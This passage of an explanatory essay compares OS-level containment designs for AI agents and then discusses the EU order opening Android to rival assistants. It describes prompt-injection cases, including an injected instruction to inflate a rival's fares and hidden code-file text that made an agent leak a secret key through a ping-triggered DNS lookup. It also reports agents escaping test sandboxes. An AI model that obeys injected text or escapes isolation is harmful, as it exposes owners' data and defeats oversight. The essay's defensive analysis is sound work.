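*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates apps by giving each its own instance of the language model. A central hub passes requests between apps in a defined format, with the user's permission. In one case, a ride app includes an instruction for the model to inflate a competitor's fares whenever the user compares prices. Isolation keeps that instruction in the ride app's own model instance, so it can't reach the competitor's. IsolateGPT provided the same functions as a comparable system without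 isolation, and it added less than 30% to the running time for 75.73% of test queries. In the hotel example, the email app would have to request a deletion in the photo app through the hub, and the owner would get a prompt.

### Checks built into the operating system

Progent runs beside the agent. When users add it as a go-between without changing the agent's code, it can't cover the agent's built-in tools. ActPlane moves the check into the Linux kernel. An agent that has read the project's files turns the project's vague rules into precise ones, which the kernel enforces. For example, one rule blocks any `git commit` unless the tests have already passed. When the kernel blocks an action, the agent gets an explanation of which rule it broke, while an ordinary sandbox would return only an error code.

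ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues, lets an agent write its own rules. It limits the danger by loading the important rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but can't loosen these rules. On 361 tasks for personal assistants, with safety rules loaded this way, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. The remaining 26% is a lot for a household that wants to trust an agent with its files. On a benchmark of rule violations, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many as the alternatives, which included filters on prompts and tool calls. Speed is no great obstacle, since it slowed agents' work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

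For phones, *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds parts of Android around agents. It replaces private details with placeholders before the agent receives them, so the agent gets a label for a payment card instead of its number. To pay, the agent passes the label to a trusted part of the system, which checks the policy, asks the owner if necessary and fills in the real number. The system also tracks where the private value goes afterwards.

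This is close to the protection needed against the hostile email, because a model can't send out a number it never received. The evidence is thin, though. The system passed five security checks, but on a payment app that the researchers built and labelled for the purpose. They don't report how the protection would work with ordinary apps, whose developers haven't marked the sensitive fields. On 30 tasks that they also wrote themselves, the OpenClaw agent's average completion rate rose from 54.44% on standard Android to 75.56%, mostly because of better ways of reading apps and notifications. This suggests that an operating system can add security checks for agents and still make them more useful.

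OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark, tests desktop agents on deliberate misuse, prompt injection and their own errors. It scores the agents' behavior, so it can't show whether a limit outside the model would have prevented the harm. No published study seems to have run the same attacks on Copilot Actions, Siri AI, Gemini and Alexa+, which would be the most direct test of the designs compared here.

### Broad policies, permitted channels and flaws in the sandbox

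The simplest way containment fails is through a policy that is too broad, such as one that lets an agent write to a whole user folder. Narrowing the policy helps, but it must still leave open any channel the agent needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents and classes all of them as failures of information flow, meaning that data or instructions moved between places that should have been kept separate. It names excessive access as a cause in only about half.

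One of the eleven shows that even a minor network command can leak data. Claude Code asked people to approve many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it let `ping` run without asking because `ping` normally just tests whether another computer responds. Hidden text in a code file told the agent to read a secret key and put it into the address it pinged. When the computer looked up that address through the internet's directory service, the lookup sent the key to the attacker. A network block on the whole container would have stopped the leak that the list of harmless-looking commands allowed.

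Researchers try to close such gaps with information-flow control. The system labels private data, extends the label to every program or file the data reaches, and blocks anything with that label from leaving. ActPlane can express the rule that data from a password file must not reach the network, even if a script first copies the passwords elsewhere.

A language model mixes everything it reads, so after an email agent has read one private message, any sentence it writes might contain something from that message. A strict system would have to treat every later email as private and block it, while a lenient one would let details from the passport scan out in a reply. Zhao and colleagues' placeholders avoid part of the problem by keeping the most sensitive values away from the model, but an agent still has to read a letter to summarise it.

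Sandboxes also control access coarsely. *AgentKernel* (2026) criticises their isolation as mostly binary, inside or outside, and proposes limits that change with the source of the agent's information. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then have fewer permissions than one that has read only the owner's request. Siri AI's use of the device's state may work in a similar way.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* describes a practical way to combine a sandbox that has no network connection with a guard that examines each request to send something out. If the guard approves, the program around the agent makes the connection. Legitimate messages get through, but a script inside the sandbox can't send anything by itself. The owner still depends on the guard's judgement, so an attack that resembles the owner's request can succeed. But getting a request past the guard is the attacker's only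 remaining route, so developers can concentrate their testing on it.

A sandbox can also have flaws. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that in 2026, AI agents under test escaped their isolation and reached outside systems. The software that enforces a limit therefore has to withstand a program that actively tries to get around it, much as a kernel has to withstand a hostile app. Microsoft is adding micro-virtual-machines for this reason.

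One disadvantage of putting protection in the operating system is that a flaw in a shared sandbox exposes every agent that relies on it, while a flaw in one app's safeguard exposes only that app's users. But the operating system's vendor can fix the flaw for every affected agent with one update, and it has more money and staff to do so than most app developers. Whether it will depends on its policy. Microsoft has not said whether MXC is a security boundary, so its policy is unclear for the Windows design for which this matters most.

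### Power over rival assistants

Letting the operating system decide which agents may act gives the system's owner power over competitors. Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, argues that system-level access is what turns an AI from a chatbot into an agent. Google has largely reserved that access for its own AI on Android phones, which about 60% of the EU's mobile users have. A rival offering a phone agent therefore loses most of its European market.

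The European Commission's July 2026 order covers eleven Android features. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) lists five that Google may restrict to certified assistants, including AppFunctions and screen automation. A certified assistant will be able to draft messages in Gmail, manage calendar events, read and write texts, and place phone calls. Google can't revoke an assistant's certification, but it can remove the independent body that granted it.

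Google replies that deep permissions for outside apps bypass safety guardrails and risk a security catastrophe, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, made a milder version of the argument to CNBC, according to Notebookcheck. Apple (2026) had told the Commission in May that the Commission's draft measures would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks", in a submission with a separate part on actions in apps and the system. Apple is hardly neutral, because it has its own assistant and platform to protect.

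A hijacked assistant that can read texts and send email could steal private data. The Commission's order makes six features available without certification, including continuous access to the microphone and on-screen content if the owner consents. An assistant with continuous screen access and an internet connection could leak a private conversation without tapping any buttons. Google can ask the Commission to move such a feature onto the restricted list, but it must show good cause.

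Google's position is weaker because its own services don't follow the stricter rules. According to The Hacker News, they currently use the phone's sensors with reduced consent steps and fewer privacy indicators, whereas other companies' apps must get consent while running. If those steps protect people from a hijacked assistant, they should also apply to Gemini, which researchers have hijacked more than once.

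The order itself might also hurt competition. In *EU's Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026), Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics argues that Europeans could end up with fewer assistants. That is possible if Google withholds its own features, and Gemini's task automation still hasn't reached the EU. But withholding them would be Google's choice, and the effect on rivals would depend on how many build assistants for Android once they have access.

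Much of the conflict comes from keeping safeguards in Gemini, because safeguards there don't carry over to a rival's assistant. Certification matters less when the operating system sets the limits. For example, OpenAI's agent can run in a Microsoft container without Microsoft having to certify it as trustworthy, because Windows limits what the agent can reach either way.
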